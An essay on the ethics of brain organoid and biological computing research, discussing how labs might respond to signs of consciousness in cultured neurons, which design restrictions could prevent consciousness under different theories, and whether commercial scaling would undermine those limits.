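Kreitmair, in *Consciousness and the Ethics of Human Brain Organoid Research* (2023), argues that it is a mistake to give a culture more protection the higher it scores. She thinks something either has experiences or doesn't, and that what it is owed depends on what those experiences are like. She compares a being that can experience only light and dark with one that has a thousand possible experiences. Both are conscious, but she thinks the death of the second would be a greater loss. PCI can't distinguish them, because it reduces the brain's response to a single number.

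Kreitmair concludes that people will have to decide how much risk of mistreating an organoid they will accept. She is right that a score can't determine what people owe a culture. But a laboratory can take an easy precaution without knowing what an experience is like, just as a vet can treat an injured animal for pain without knowing exactly how the injury feels.

**Pausing** the task is the easiest response to justify, because it is reversible and leaves time to repeat the test. A simple way to think about it is to compare the expected harm with the cost. If p is the probability that the culture is conscious, h is the harm of continuing if it is, and c is the cost of stopping, a pause is worthwhile when:

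p · h > c

In the earlier example, a positive result from a fairly accurate test raised the probability from 0.1% to 1.9%. At 1.9%, a pause is worthwhile if the possible harm is more than about 53 times the cost of pausing. FinalSpark charges universities $1,000 a month for four organoids, so a day without one of them costs about $8, and the possible harm wouldn't have to be very large to justify a pause. The cost could be higher if the pause ruined a long experiment.

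How much is lost by stopping work on a culture also depends on what the culture is for. Jackson cites the philosopher Tomasz Żuradzki, who distinguishes the error of harming something that matters morally from that of banning useful research on something that doesn't. He argues that people who favour precaution need to justify treating the first error as worse. His point is strongest in medicine, where stopping an experiment on Alzheimer's disease might delay a treatment. It is weaker when a customer could run the same task on an ordinary computer.

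A pause doesn't stop the culture's spontaneous activity, however. Koplin and Savulescu worry about sensory deprivation, and a lack of input might be even worse for a conscious culture than ordinary input. The operator could start by turning off the stimulation most likely to be unpleasant, such as strong random pulses, and continue gentler input.

**Sedation** goes further, and was part of the BrainEx plan. It makes most sense when the evidence points specifically to suffering, or when a positive result holds up on repeated testing. But nobody has shown that a drug that ends experience in people would also end it in a culture. Ketamine would be a poor choice because people often have vivid experiences under it. A toxin that left neurons unable to fire would be a safer choice, even if integrated information theory is right.

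Long sedation could leave a culture more active than it was before. In 1998 Gina Turrigiano and colleagues silenced cultures of cortical neurons for two days and found that the connections through which the neurons excite one another became stronger. The operator would therefore need to watch a culture closely as the drug wore off.

**Continued care** would be right if a culture had experiences worth having, or if nobody could tell whether it did. Some ethicists have suggested retiring animals with enhanced minds to sanctuaries instead of killing them after an experiment. A flat culture might need only a few more months of feeding, but the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that the oldest documented organoids have lived for five years. It's also unclear what care would involve beyond keeping the cells alive. Jackson asks what a sentient organoid's basic needs would be and whether they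 would depend on which brain region it resembled.

**Disposal** ends any suffering for certain and allows a full examination of the tissue. It also destroys the culture that could best help researchers check whether the result was a false alarm, and disposal would be a loss if the culture's experiences were neutral or pleasant. The case for disposal is strongest if a culture shows signs of distress that neither a change of input nor sedation can stop. Researchers should then sedate it before preserving the tissue, as they would anaesthetise an animal.

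Jackson leaves open whether researchers should have to stop at the first evidence of sentience or could continue while reducing any suffering. UK law allows the second approach for animals. Of about 2.8 million animal procedures in 2022, 41,418 caused severe suffering. People who accept those experiments may find it odd to end a whole line of research over an ambiguous signal from a cluster of cells, but those who object to them are unlikely to want to repeat the practice with a new kind of subject.

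If a result is ambiguous, it makes sense for the laboratory to pause, repeat the test on fresh recordings, and then examine another culture from the same batch. If the result persists, the laboratory should also stop growing cultures of that type until it understands why. FinalSpark has used hundreds of organoids a year, so a warning about one could matter much more for the organoids that would otherwise be grown after it.

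## Which design choices might keep a system from becoming conscious?

If a laboratory could be sure its cultures would never become conscious, it wouldn't need a plan for pausing or sedating them. Builders have some control over a culture's size, structure, input and lifespan, and any of these might affect whether it could have experiences. But without a validated test for consciousness, nobody can show by experiment that a design restriction works, so for now the case for most restrictions depends on a theory of consciousness. A few restrictions would only make suffering less likely in a culture that was conscious anyway.

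### What ethicists have proposed

Koplin and Savulescu's *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, the most detailed published proposal, would leave organoids under ordinary stem cell rules until they resemble a 20-week fetal brain. Some researchers think consciousness begins at about 25 weeks and pain at about 30, so the threshold includes a margin for error.

Past that point, Koplin and Savulescu would allow researchers to use organoids only if non-sentient material won't do. They say researchers should use as few organoids as possible, choose a type with no more potential for suffering than the work requires, and give an anaesthetic before any experiment that might cause pain. Gene editing is the only one of their measures that would alter an organoid to make it less capable of consciousness. They think it might one day do this, or stop the organoid having unpleasant experiences.

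Niikawa and colleagues accept most of this but don't think an organoid below the 20-week threshold is necessarily safe, since it might already be conscious under integrated information theory. They would rank organoids by how sophisticated their good and bad experiences might be, and require researchers to use a lower-ranked type whenever it would suffice. They admit it's hard to tell which organoids could have good or bad experiences at all, so nobody could rank them reliably yet.

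In their 2023 framework, Kagan and colleagues propose no design restrictions, but they endorse the "subsidiarity principle", that researchers should experiment on whatever has the lowest moral status. They use it to argue for testing drugs on neural cultures instead of animals. The principle would also support using a flat culture instead of an assembloid when either could do the task.

These three proposals aren't independent, because Savulescu co-wrote the first and third, and Tsutomu Sawai co-wrote the second and third. Jonathan Birch comes closer to a design rule by suggesting that governments could ban organoids with a working brainstem. Most of the other restrictions below are inferences from theories of consciousness, and nobody named here has proposed them as rules.

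### Restrictions on the tissue

Limiting the number of cells would leave less room for complicated structure. The limit would be fairly easy to check, because technicians count cells before putting them on a chip and can measure an organoid's size. But no theory gives a cut-off, and Koplin and Savulescu's minimum applies to the number of organoids, not the number of cells in each. The two limits can conflict. If a company replaced one organoid of 800,000 cells with eight of 100,000, each would be simpler, but eight things might suffer instead of one.

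Cell count is also a poor guide to what a culture is doing. According to Hindustan Times' *Spark notes*, Cortical Labs used about 800,000 cells to play Pong and later about 200,000 to play Doom, a far more complicated game.

Neurons grown in a flat layer lack the layered structure and long-distance connections of a real cortex, and anyone with a microscope could check that a culture is flat. According to *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*, both flat cultures and organoids can store information briefly and do some computing tasks, so a flat layer would be enough for some tasks. However, these neurons still form loops with their neighbours.

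Limiting a culture to a single brain region removes the specialised systems that a global workspace would connect. This restriction follows from Wood and colleagues' concern about organoids with several regions. It is harder to check than whether the culture is flat, because technicians would have to stain some of the cultures or measure which genes their cells use. Even an organoid guided towards one region can contain stray cells of other types.

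Birch's rule covers the brainstem. A ban on loops between the thalamus and the cortex is an inference from fetal development, since some researchers think conscious pain depends on that connection. A laboratory could comply by never fusing thalamus and cortex organoids, and an inspector could look for both cell types and test whether signals pass between them. The inspector would also have to examine the electronics, because software could create the same loop by relaying spikes back and forth between a thalamus organoid on one chip and a cortex organoid on another.

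Leaving out pain-sensing cells would change very little, because cultures made only of cortical neurons already lack them. It removes the usual first step of nociception, and researchers could check for the cells by measuring gene activity. But Lavazza said in Live Science's *Tiny 'brains' grown in the lab could become conscious and feel pain* that an assembloid could feasibly feel pain without such cells if it had the necessary circuits. Researchers have already built part of the pain pathway in a Stanford assembloid.

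A short life keeps tissue immature. FinalSpark's organoids go onto electrodes at 12 weeks, so a maximum age of 20 weeks would leave only eight weeks for computing. An inspector could check an organoid's age from dated records. However, Koplin and Savulescu's threshold concerns how closely an organoid resembles a fetal brain, and a 20-week-old organoid may be more or less mature than a fetus of that age. A short life would also limit how long any one culture could suffer, but if the company replaced each culture every eight weeks, the total time cultures spent in use would stay the same.

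### Why a feed-forward circuit has zero Φ

In a feed-forward circuit, signals never return to a part they have already passed through. Integrated information theory implies that such a circuit can't be conscious as a whole, however large it is.

Under the theory, each part of a unified system must both affect the rest and be affected by it. Suppose someone outside a device sets its first switch, and a second switch copies the first. No connections run from the second switch back to the first, so cutting all connections in that direction changes nothing, and Φ is zero. Φ is also zero for a feed-forward circuit with a million units, because the units at the start receive nothing from the others.

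Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch make this argument in *Consciousness* (2014). On their theory, for example, feed-forward software that finds cats in pictures or reads postcodes does so unconsciously. They add that a feed-forward network can imitate a network with loops for a limited number of steps, although it usually needs many more units.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares two small networks. The first has four units, each of which switches on if an odd number of the other three were on a moment earlier, with random errors 15% to 22% of the time. The second is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it with about 70% reliability. The input is the first unit's state, and the output is the state of a chosen unit two steps later. In both networks, the output matches the input about 58% of the time, whatever the starting state. But the first network,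 which has loops, has a Φ of 0.28 bits, while the chain has a Φ of zero.

This matters for checking compliance, because an inspector who saw only those inputs and the outputs two steps later couldn't tell the networks apart. The networks match only at that delay. After one step, the chance that the output is on can differ between them by up to 48 percentage points, and after three steps by up to about 7. An inspector would therefore need to test many delays, and preferably disturb units in the middle of the network as well.

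Some critics doubt that feedback should matter this much. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) considers a feed-forward system with as many states as a system with loops. The two perform the same computation equally efficiently and differ only in feedback. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on what a system computes has little reason to believe that only one of them is conscious. But recurrent processing theory also requires loops for consciousness, so feed-forward wiring would rule out consciousness under at least two theories that most other restrictions don't satisfy.

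### Why living cultures grow loops

The neurons in a culture connect to whatever their fibres reach, without anyone designing the wiring. Some of these connections inevitably form loops that carry signals back to the neurons that sent them.

Feedback loops are hard to avoid when neurons connect at random. If each neuron connects to *k* others, the expected number of pairs connected in both directions is about *k*²/2, and the expected number of three-neuron loops is about *k*³/3, however many neurons there are. With 100 connections per neuron, that is about 5,000 pairs and 333,000 three-neuron loops. Real neurons are more likely to connect to near neighbours, which makes short loops even more common. To avoid loops by chance, each neuron would need fewer than one connection on average, and such a network would hardly pass signals.

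Engineers can make signals travel mostly one way between groups of neurons. In 2011, Jean-Michel Peyrin and colleagues did this by joining chambers of neurons with tapering channels, which nerve fibres entered much more easily from the wide end. But the neurons within each chamber could still connect to one another and form feedback loops. Putting one neuron in each chamber might not prevent loops either, because a neuron grown alone often connects to itself.

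One-way links between chambers might make a system seem safer than it is. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes a small system that has zero integrated information as a whole because its connections run one way, but contains two smaller parts that each have some. Similarly, under the theory, a chain of cultures with one-way links wouldn't be conscious as a whole, but each culture might be.

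Researchers could look for loops by stimulating a site near the output and checking whether neurons near the input respond. A response would show that signals can travel backwards. No response would be weaker evidence that loops are absent, since the electrodes miss most of the neurons. So nobody can currently guarantee feed-forward wiring in a useful living culture, even though it is one of the restrictions with the clearest theoretical support.

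### What Brainoware leaves out

Engineers can at least remove the closed loop between a culture and its surroundings, which is different from removing the loops between neurons. Kagan and his co-authors treat a real-time closed loop as ideal, but note that researchers have also used open-loop designs and reservoir computing.

In reservoir computing, engineers send a signal into a network and train a separate program to interpret the resulting activity. *Minimal approach to neuro-inspired information processing* explains that the traditional version uses the brief responses of a randomly connected artificial network. The reservoir doesn't have to be a network, though. In 2003 Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used a bucket of water. Motors turned recordings of the words "zero" and "one" into ripples, a camera filmed the surface, and a simple program learned to tell the words apart.

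Brainoware, which Feng Guo's laboratory at Indiana University described in *Nature Electronics* in 2023, used a human brain organoid in place of the water. In one task, it had to identify which of eight men was speaking from recordings of Japanese vowels. It worked in four steps:

1. Ordinary computer hardware converted each recording into a pattern of electrical pulses.
2. A dense electrode array delivered the pulses to the organoid, and activity spread through the tissue and faded.
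3. The array recorded how often neurons fired near each electrode.
4. A program used those firing rates to calculate a score for each speaker and chose the highest.

The last step used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, according to *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*. The score for speaker *j* has the form:

score_j = b_j + w_j1·x_1 + w_j2·x_2 + … + w_jn·x_n

Here x_1 to x_n are the firing rates, and the program adjusts the *b* and *w* values until its answers fit the training recordings. Guo describes this output layer as the part that learns to interpret the organoid. The organoid received no information about which answers were right.

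Brainoware's accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In a second task, it predicted the next values of a chaotic equation with a regression score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Talavera and Ulmann report that it needed only four passes through the training data, while a conventional program did better but needed 50.

Brainoware's design leaves out much of what made DishBrain worrying. The organoid had no paddle to move, its output didn't change its next input, and it received no random pulses after a mistake. If consciousness requires a body that acts on its surroundings, as the enactive theory holds, this organoid was no closer to consciousness than one in storage. An inspector could read the software to confirm that nothing recorded from the tissue affects its later input. The inspection should cover any automatic adjustment that strengthens the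 pulses when the tissue goes quiet, because that would make the input depend on the tissue's activity.

But the design keeps the organoid, with its loops and its mixture of cell types. The loops help make it useful because activity from the start of a vowel needs to persist until the end arrives. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* explains that the connections in a standard artificial reservoir stay fixed. However, *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that stimulation in Brainoware altered how parts of the organoid's network worked together, so the tissue changed as well as the outer program.

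Under recurrent processing theory or integrated information theory, Brainoware raises the same concern as any other organoid. Koplin and Savulescu's replacement rule would work better here than changing the design. Under this rule, if the organoid might be conscious and ordinary software can recognise the speaker, the laboratory should use the software.

### Could feedback feel unpleasant?

DishBrain's cultures received random pulses whenever they missed the ball. In *Tech firms are making computer chips with human cells*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Sawai suggested that such a system might start to experience unpredictable stimulation as pain and predictable stimulation as pleasure. They didn't propose a ban.

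Their article includes a reply from Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs, who said that neurons in a dish couldn't be distressed because there was no evidence that they had experiences, and couldn't feel pain because they had no pain receptors. He added that neurons evolved to process information, and that leaving them completely unstimulated, as laboratories normally do, is unnatural for them.

Kagan was right that nobody had evidence of distress, but no available test could have detected any. His point about receptors is weak for the same reason as the restriction on pain-sensing cells. His last point is better, since a conscious culture might well be worse off with no input. That supports giving cultures some stimulation, but not random pulses at twice the usual voltage.

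Some evidence suggests that unpredictability can be unpleasant even when the stimulus is harmless. In 2007 Cyril Herry and colleagues played tones to mice and people. Irregularly timed tones produced more sustained activity in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, than regular ones did, and the mice behaved more anxiously. But people also seek out uncertainty, for example by paying to watch football matches because they don't know who will win. Whether a surprise is unpleasant seems to depend on other parts of the brain that evaluate it, such as the amygdala, which a flat layer of cortical neurons lacks.

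Today's cultures therefore probably don't find random pulses unpleasant. The worry would be more serious for an organoid that resembled the limbic system, the set of brain regions that includes the amygdala. Niikawa and colleagues suggest that such an organoid might have primitive emotions if it were conscious.

Reward-only feedback may not prevent unpleasant experiences, because nobody knows which pulses a conscious culture would find rewarding. A regular burst intended as a reward might feel like an alarm. Withholding a reward can also be unpleasant. In 1928 the psychologist Otto Tinklepaugh let monkeys watch him hide a banana, then secretly replaced it with lettuce. The monkeys normally ate lettuce but often refused it when they expected banana, and one shrieked at the people watching. A culture would need some kind of expectation to be disappointed like this, and more capable cultures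 would be more likely to have one.

Removing the punishment might also prevent learning. DishBrain's cultures didn't improve when silence replaced the random pulses after a miss. That was one task with one kind of culture, so reward-only feedback could still work with other tasks or cultures.

Neutral feedback would use equally strong, equally regular pulses after hits and misses, changing only which electrodes deliver them, so that researchers don't deliberately give the culture something worse after a mistake. But if the DishBrain team is right that cultures learn by avoiding surprising input, this feedback might not train them, because neither pattern would be more surprising than the other. A more modest change would be to keep the random pulses but make them no stronger or longer than the regular ones. Researchers could then test whether the extra voltage and duration help the culture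 learn.

The pole-balancing organoids suggest another approach. Their training pulses were meant to change particular connections, so the method didn't depend on the organoid preferring one kind of input. Neuroscience News' *Brain Organoids Learn to Solve Tasks* calls the algorithm that chose the pulses an "artificial coach". Since the pulses came after poor performance, someone else could call them punishment, and we can't tell from either name how they would feel to a conscious organoid.

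A reservoir needs no feedback, so it avoids the worry about punishment. But its input may still be unpredictable. Speech is irregular, so an organoid that receives one recording after another gets a lot of input it can't predict. If unpredictable pulses were unpleasant in themselves, ordinary use could be unpleasant too.

A rule about feedback would at least be easy to enforce, because the software can log the time, place and strength of every pulse. An inspector could compare the log with the permitted patterns without knowing anything about the culture's experiences.

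### Drugs and gene editing

An anaesthetic might suppress experience in a biological computer, but the computer also has to keep working. The drugs in the BrainEx experiment blocked neural activity, so they would have stopped any computing as well.

A lighter dose of anaesthetic might leave enough activity for some tasks. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were studying anaesthetised cats when they discovered that neurons in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles. An anaesthetised cortex can therefore still distinguish some inputs, and a lightly sedated organoid might still work as a reservoir. Researchers could test that directly and measure the concentration of the drug in the nutrient fluid, but they couldn't confirm that the drug had removed any experience.

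Partial sedation could make an organoid's experiences worse. Niikawa and colleagues imagine a case in which organoids have bad experiences when their level of consciousness, estimated from their glucose consumption, is too low. They have no evidence that this happens, but if it did, the right precaution would be to keep the tissue more active.

Gene editing would be more permanent, and sequencing the cells would show whether a laboratory had made the required change. But nobody has found a gene that is necessary for consciousness but not for computation by neurons, so it's unclear which change to require. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, has a rare combination of genetic variants and feels almost no pain or anxiety. Copying her variants might reduce suffering, but it wouldn't prevent experience, since she is plainly conscious. The variants might also do nothing in a cell culture that lacks the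 circuits they affect.

### How the restrictions compare

The table shows what each restriction would achieve if a given theory were correct. "Yes" means the restriction would probably prevent consciousness, "some" means it might make consciousness less likely, and "no" means it would make little or no difference. These are rough inferences from what each theory requires, and supporters of the theories might dispute some of them.

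| Restriction | Global workspace | Recurrent processing | Integrated information | Brainstem-based | Enactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer cells | some | no | some | some | no |
| Flat layer | some | no | no | yes | no |
| Single region, not brainstem | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| No brainstem or thalamus-cortex loop | some | no | no | yes | no |
| No pain-sensing cells | no | no | no | no | no |
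| No punishing feedback | no | no | no | no | no |
| No closed loop | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Short life | some | some | no | some | no |
| Drugs that stop all firing | yes | yes | depends on the drug | yes | yes |
| Gene editing | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Feed-forward wiring | yes | yes | yes | unclear | no |

Removing pain-sensing cells or punishing feedback is marked "no" under every theory because these measures address suffering rather than consciousness, though they could still be worth adopting. The entry for drugs under integrated information theory depends on whether the drug leaves neurons unable to fire or able to fire but inactive.

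Using a culture made from one cortical region, without a closed loop, would reassure supporters of three of the five theories, but it would do almost nothing to reassure supporters of recurrent processing theory or integrated information theory. Those two theories suggest using either feed-forward wiring, which engineers can't yet guarantee in living tissue, or drugs that stop the neurons firing, which would also stop the computer from working.

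### Non-human cells

Some people might be more comfortable with a computer made from rat or mouse neurons, and it would avoid questions about whether human donors gave proper consent or deserve a share of the profits. Those are good reasons to consider it, but they have nothing to do with whether the culture is conscious.

Mouse neurons can evidently support consciousness, since most researchers accept that mice are conscious. DishBrain's mouse and human cultures both improved at Pong, and none of the five theories in the table depends on the species the cells came from. One of the views that Birch takes seriously does tie sentience to brain mechanisms found only in primates, and if it is right, a culture of mouse cells couldn't be sentient. But today's human cultures almost certainly lack those mechanisms too, so replacing human cells with mouse cells would make no difference to them.

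Human cells could matter indirectly if they formed more complex networks. Savulescu and colleagues note that DishBrain's human neurons learned faster than its mouse neurons. But faster learning isn't good evidence of experience, and a large, well-organised mouse organoid might be a stronger candidate for consciousness than a thin layer of human cells.

Savulescu and colleagues also ask whether using a biological computer for mental work would be worse than using an ox to pull a cart. People who work an ox have to consider its welfare because it can suffer, and they would have to do the same for a sentient culture grown from an ox's cells.

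## Would those limits hold as the systems are made more capable?

A company can easily keep to a design restriction as long as its product still does everything customers want. If a flat culture from one brain region is enough, nobody has a commercial reason to build an assembloid. But customers will probably want systems that can do harder tasks, and those tasks may need the features that the restrictions remove.

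### Why useful computing might favour worrying features

Suppose a company wants a culture to steer a delivery robot through a crowded shop. The culture would have to remember where a child was a second ago, combine signals from several sensors and learn from collisions. In a brain, activity circulating in loops helps hold information for a few seconds, connections between specialised regions help combine signals, and feedback guides learning. Training also takes time, so a company that replaced its cultures every eight weeks would keep losing what they had learned. An engineer would therefore have reasons to want more cells, more regions, a closed loop and a longer life for the culture.

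Discover Magazine's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* (2023) describes a similar conflict in medical research, where the more an organoid resembles a brain, the more useful it becomes and the harder it is to justify using. The conflict should be weaker in computing. A scientist studying autism needs tissue that develops as a brain does, whereas the robot's owner doesn't care what the tissue is like as long as the robot avoids the child.

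Still, some evidence supports the argument. In the Tokyo experiment, only the three-organoid networks improved, and DishBrain's cultures stopped improving when a miss was not followed by random pulses. *Model systems for emulating human tissue and physiology in psychiatric research* calls organoids a promising platform for advanced uses because, by 12 months, they have extensive electrical activity, insulated nerve fibres and active genes linked to learning.

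Developers want some of these features too. FinalSpark used to buy ready-made neural stem cells but can now start from pluripotent ones, which it says will let it grow organoids of different brain regions and keep them alive longer. The Bleeding Edge Biology blog article *Organoid Intelligence* reports that researchers hope to increase the number of cells per organoid from about 50,000 to 10 million.

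### Improvements that didn't need more brain-like tissue

Hon Weng Chong, the founder of Cortical Labs, told Thought Economics that his company instead wants to keep removing neurons until it finds the smallest group that still behaves intelligently. In *Living computers* (Frazis, 2026), he explains that smaller cultures are easier to understand, cheaper to produce and easier to replicate. Commercial pressure can therefore favour simpler tissue.

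The company's best-known example is less convincing. Its cultures played Doom with about a quarter as many neurons as DishBrain used for Pong, but they had a lot of help from software. Chong says an ordinary neural network converted the game's images into signals for the cells, and a second program that learns by trial and error ran alongside them. The system stopped working when the neurons were missing or when it received fake spikes. This shows that the system depended on the neurons, but not how much they contributed to its skill.

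The Doom example suggests that engineers can make a biological computer more capable by improving its software without changing the tissue. So does Brainoware, which recognised speakers without a closed loop. Better electrodes might also help, since 60 electrodes pick up so little of a culture's activity. But if most of the capability comes from the software, customers may see little reason to pay for neurons.

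Chong also reports that growing neurons in small wells joined by channels gave the company more control and better results than letting them spread freely, and that mixtures of cell types learned better and lived longer than a single type. He gives no figures for either claim. Channels could make signals travel mostly one way, which some theories imply would make consciousness less likely, or they could join groups of neurons into something more like connected brain regions. The company's cultures would seem less worrying than before to someone who looked only at cell count, but their structure has become more elaborate.

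Greater capability seems to conflict least with limits on cell count, which few theories treat as decisive for consciousness, and more with limits on feedback and connected regions. The evidence comes from a handful of simple tasks, and nobody knows which features a commercially useful task would need.

### What happened to organoids kept for five years

Tissue can also change without anyone redesigning it. In August 2026 Irene Faravelli, Noelia Antón-Bolaños and colleagues in Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard published *Human brain organoids record the passage of time over multiple years* in *Nature*. They had grown organoids resembling the cortex from human stem cells and kept them alive for more than five years. Harvard describes each as the size of a peppercorn, with over a million cells. Tangermann (2026) reports in *We Are Admittedly Creeped Out by These Chunks of Human Brain Matter*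 that the previous survival record was 694 days, and that the team grew 34 organoids and measured their gene activity every six months.

The cells matured on roughly a human timetable. The organoids produced varied neurons and support cells, and their gene activity and the chemical marks on their DNA came to resemble those of a brain after birth. Those marks change predictably with age, so the team could reliably estimate an organoid's age using statistical "clocks" based on human brain tissue.

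The organoids' electrical activity did not keep pace with their aging. The Transmitter's *Five-year-old human brain organoids aged on schedule* reports that they began losing neuronal signals at about one year and lost more as they aged. The team then moved a new set of 70-day-old organoids into a fluid with less glucose and with salt levels closer to the body's. After a year, these organoids had more neurons, branches and mature connections, and stronger network activity, than organoids in the usual fluid. They were still producing bursts of activity after two years.

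The long-lived organoids remained anatomically simple. Scientific American's *‘Mini brains’ kept alive for years appear to age like real brains* says that brain organoids have very little in common with a working human brain, and NIH's *Brain organoid maturation is driven by a lifelike developmental clock* (2026) lists greater anatomical complexity as a possible goal for future work. Alysson Muotri, who also grows long-lived organoids, told The Transmitter that gene activity doesn't always show which proteins a cell makes, so the cells may be less mature than they seem. A five-year-old organoid is nothing like a five-year-old child's brain, and signs that its cells have matured are not evidence that it has experiences.

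The study is a problem for age-based restrictions because two organoids of the same age can differ greatly in electrical activity depending on the fluid around them. An inspector would need to know the fluid's composition as well as the organoid's age.

An organoid's start date can also be a poor guide to how developed it is. The team mixed immature cells from nine-month-old organoids with cells from 15-day-old ones. The older cells skipped early steps and within two weeks produced types of neuron that normally appear at about two months. A company could start a "new" organoid from old cells, and a rule that counted from the day of mixing would treat it as young. Arlotta also wants the field to find ways to mature organoids faster, because few laboratories can wait five years. If researchers find them, a 20-week limit will allow much more development than it does now.

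### What the developers plan to build

In August 2026 Cortical Labs and the data centre company DayOne showed a rack of 20 CL1 units at the National University of Singapore. Chong called it "the model we intend to replicate and scale globally", with uses such as robotics and fraud detection (NUS Medicine, 2026). The companies plan a site in Singapore with room for up to 1,000 units, according to Thought Economics.

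A thousand units with 200,000 neurons each would hold 200 million neurons, nearly three times as many as a mouse's brain. Each culture would sit in its own box, so together they wouldn't form one large brain. If the cultures were conscious, there would be a thousand separate beings to worry about.

However, Chong told Frazis that the company is working on linking units so that customers can build larger networks. Two linked CL1s could exchange signals through only 60 or so electrodes each, whereas about 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a human brain. The next model will have more electrodes, so linked units will probably be able to exchange more signals. A limit on each culture would not stop this, so regulators would have to apply the limit to the whole linked system.

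The cultures may also last longer. Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, expects to eventually keep neurons working for five to ten years, while the company now promises six months. These changes may not happen soon, since Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) puts the technology years or decades away from challenging mainstream computing.

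### What they say they would do about a conscious culture

Kagan discussed this in New Atlas' *Inventor ponders ethics of wiring human brain tissue into computers*, an interview about the framework he published with ethicists in 2023. The interviewer asked how the company would respond if it decided a system was conscious. Kagan said the approach had to be "very tiered" and repeated the framework's call for agreed terms and reliable markers.

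He thought the systems were very unlikely to develop consciousness, but said that if they did, the company would have to ask, "is it actually ethically right to test with them or not?" He pointed out that people already test on animals, which he thinks have some consciousness, and added, "We eat animals, many of us, with very little worry, but it's justifiable."

Critics have quoted that remark as a sign that Cortical Labs might keep selling cultures it knew to be conscious. The remark sounds less callous alongside what Kagan said next. He described a far future in which "little blobs of tissue in a dish" have some awareness, and said testing on them could still be worthwhile if it led to something like a cure for dementia. He called all of this very speculative.

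The context only partly helps Kagan. Many people who accept medical experiments on mice would accept his dementia example, but that example doesn't justify using a conscious culture to detect credit card fraud, which ordinary computers already do. The critics are also right that he made no promise to stop.

In StarTalk's *Synthetic Biological Intelligence with Brett Kagan*, Kagan later said that if researchers understood what causes consciousness, the company could "build around and away from that". He added that if the company became really worried, it could make its systems less like a human brain and they would still be useful. When a presenter asked what he would do if consciousness emerged anyway, he replied, "We don't have the answer to it."

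That is an honest answer, but the first part of the plan depends on knowledge that nobody has. The second part only requires the company to decide what level of concern is enough, which it could do now. Deciding later would be harder, with a thousand units running and customers relying on them.

Some critics therefore want an immediate moratorium on using living neurons as commercial computing infrastructure, but would let regulated research continue. They accept that today's cultures probably aren't sentient. But they worry that every new investment depends on cultures not mattering morally, so that assumption will be most expensive to give up just when it becomes doubtful. They also expect careful companies to lose business to careless ones, as they think has happened in factory farming.

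Cortical Labs doesn't seem to have replied to this proposal, but Kagan told New Atlas that nobody can regulate the technology yet because nobody understands it well enough. That is a fair objection to detailed rules but a weak one to a pause on sales, since the company sold the CL1 despite the same ignorance. A better objection is that a moratorium could hurt medical research, because researchers rent these machines to study epilepsy and test drugs, and commercial sales may help pay for the machines.

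### Is it wrong to design consciousness out?

Even if a restriction worked perfectly and lasted, some people would be uneasy about engineers removing a mind because it was inconvenient. Similar proposals for animals and embryos have caused the same unease.

In 2009 the philosopher Adam Shriver proposed engineering farm animals to suffer less from pain. He cited mice that lacked two enzymes and reacted normally to brief pain but much less to lasting pain. The philosopher Paul Thompson has discussed hens that are blind from birth and seem less distressed by crowding. Breeding blind hens might reduce suffering if farmers are going to crowd them anyway, but many people find the idea repugnant.

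One practical objection is that pain protects animals, so a cow that ignored an infected foot might die from the infection. This hardly applies to a culture with no body to injure. Another objection is that farmers might keep animals in even worse conditions if the animals no longer seemed to mind. Similarly, a company might advertise the cultures in its biological computers as "designed not to feel" and then use them without any further care. That would be harmless if the claim were true, but no validated test could check it.

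The hens also remain conscious. They can presumably still be frightened or enjoy a dust bath, so making them blind gives them a poorer life. This objection would apply to a culture altered to feel no pain if it still had other experiences, but not to a culture with no experiences, because it has no life that could go well or badly.

The embryo proposal is closer to that case. In 2004 William Hurlbut, a physician on the US President's Council on Bioethics, suggested a way to obtain stem cells without destroying embryos. Scientists would switch off a gene in a cell's nucleus before putting the nucleus into an egg. The resulting cluster of cells could supply stem cells but couldn't form a placenta or develop into a baby. Alexander Meissner and Rudolf Jaenisch soon made this work in mice.

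Hurlbut argued that such a cluster would never be an embryo. Critics replied that it might just be an embryo with a fatal defect, and that one gene couldn't mark the point at which something gains moral status. They disagreed because many opponents of destroying embryos think an embryo matters for what it is, whether or not it can feel anything. Someone who thinks a culture matters only if it can have experiences doesn't face the same difficulty, because if the restriction works, the culture isn't a conscious being, even a damaged one.

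In the mouse experiment, Meissner and Jaenisch later switched the gene back on in the stem cells because they needed it to make some types of tissue. A company could also reverse a restriction on a culture that got in the way of a product, by fusing another organoid to the culture or washing out a drug.

### Removing a capacity and never creating it

Blinding a sighted hen makes her worse off. If a farmer instead breeds a hen that is born blind, it's harder to say whom he has harmed, because a sighted hen from a different egg would have been a different hen. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. People can still think the farmer did wrong, perhaps because he could have bred a hen with a better life.

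A culture that is never conscious is an easier case than either hen. It can't miss anything or be worse off, so preventing it from becoming conscious doesn't wrong it. The remaining objection is that the world might have contained another happy mind, which some utilitarians would count as a loss. But few people think anyone has a duty to create happy beings, and there is little reason to expect that a mind created to detect fraud would be happy.

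Once a culture has become conscious, taking away its experiences might be a mercy if it were suffering, as an anaesthetic is for a patient, but it could also deprive the culture of experiences worth having. Permanently ending a good conscious life resembles killing, even if the cells stay alive and keep computing.

Nobody knows when a culture would become conscious, so the timing of a restriction matters morally. Growing only one cortical region from the first day is an attempt to prevent a mind from forming, while sedating an assembloid that has matured for a year may take consciousness away from something that already has it.
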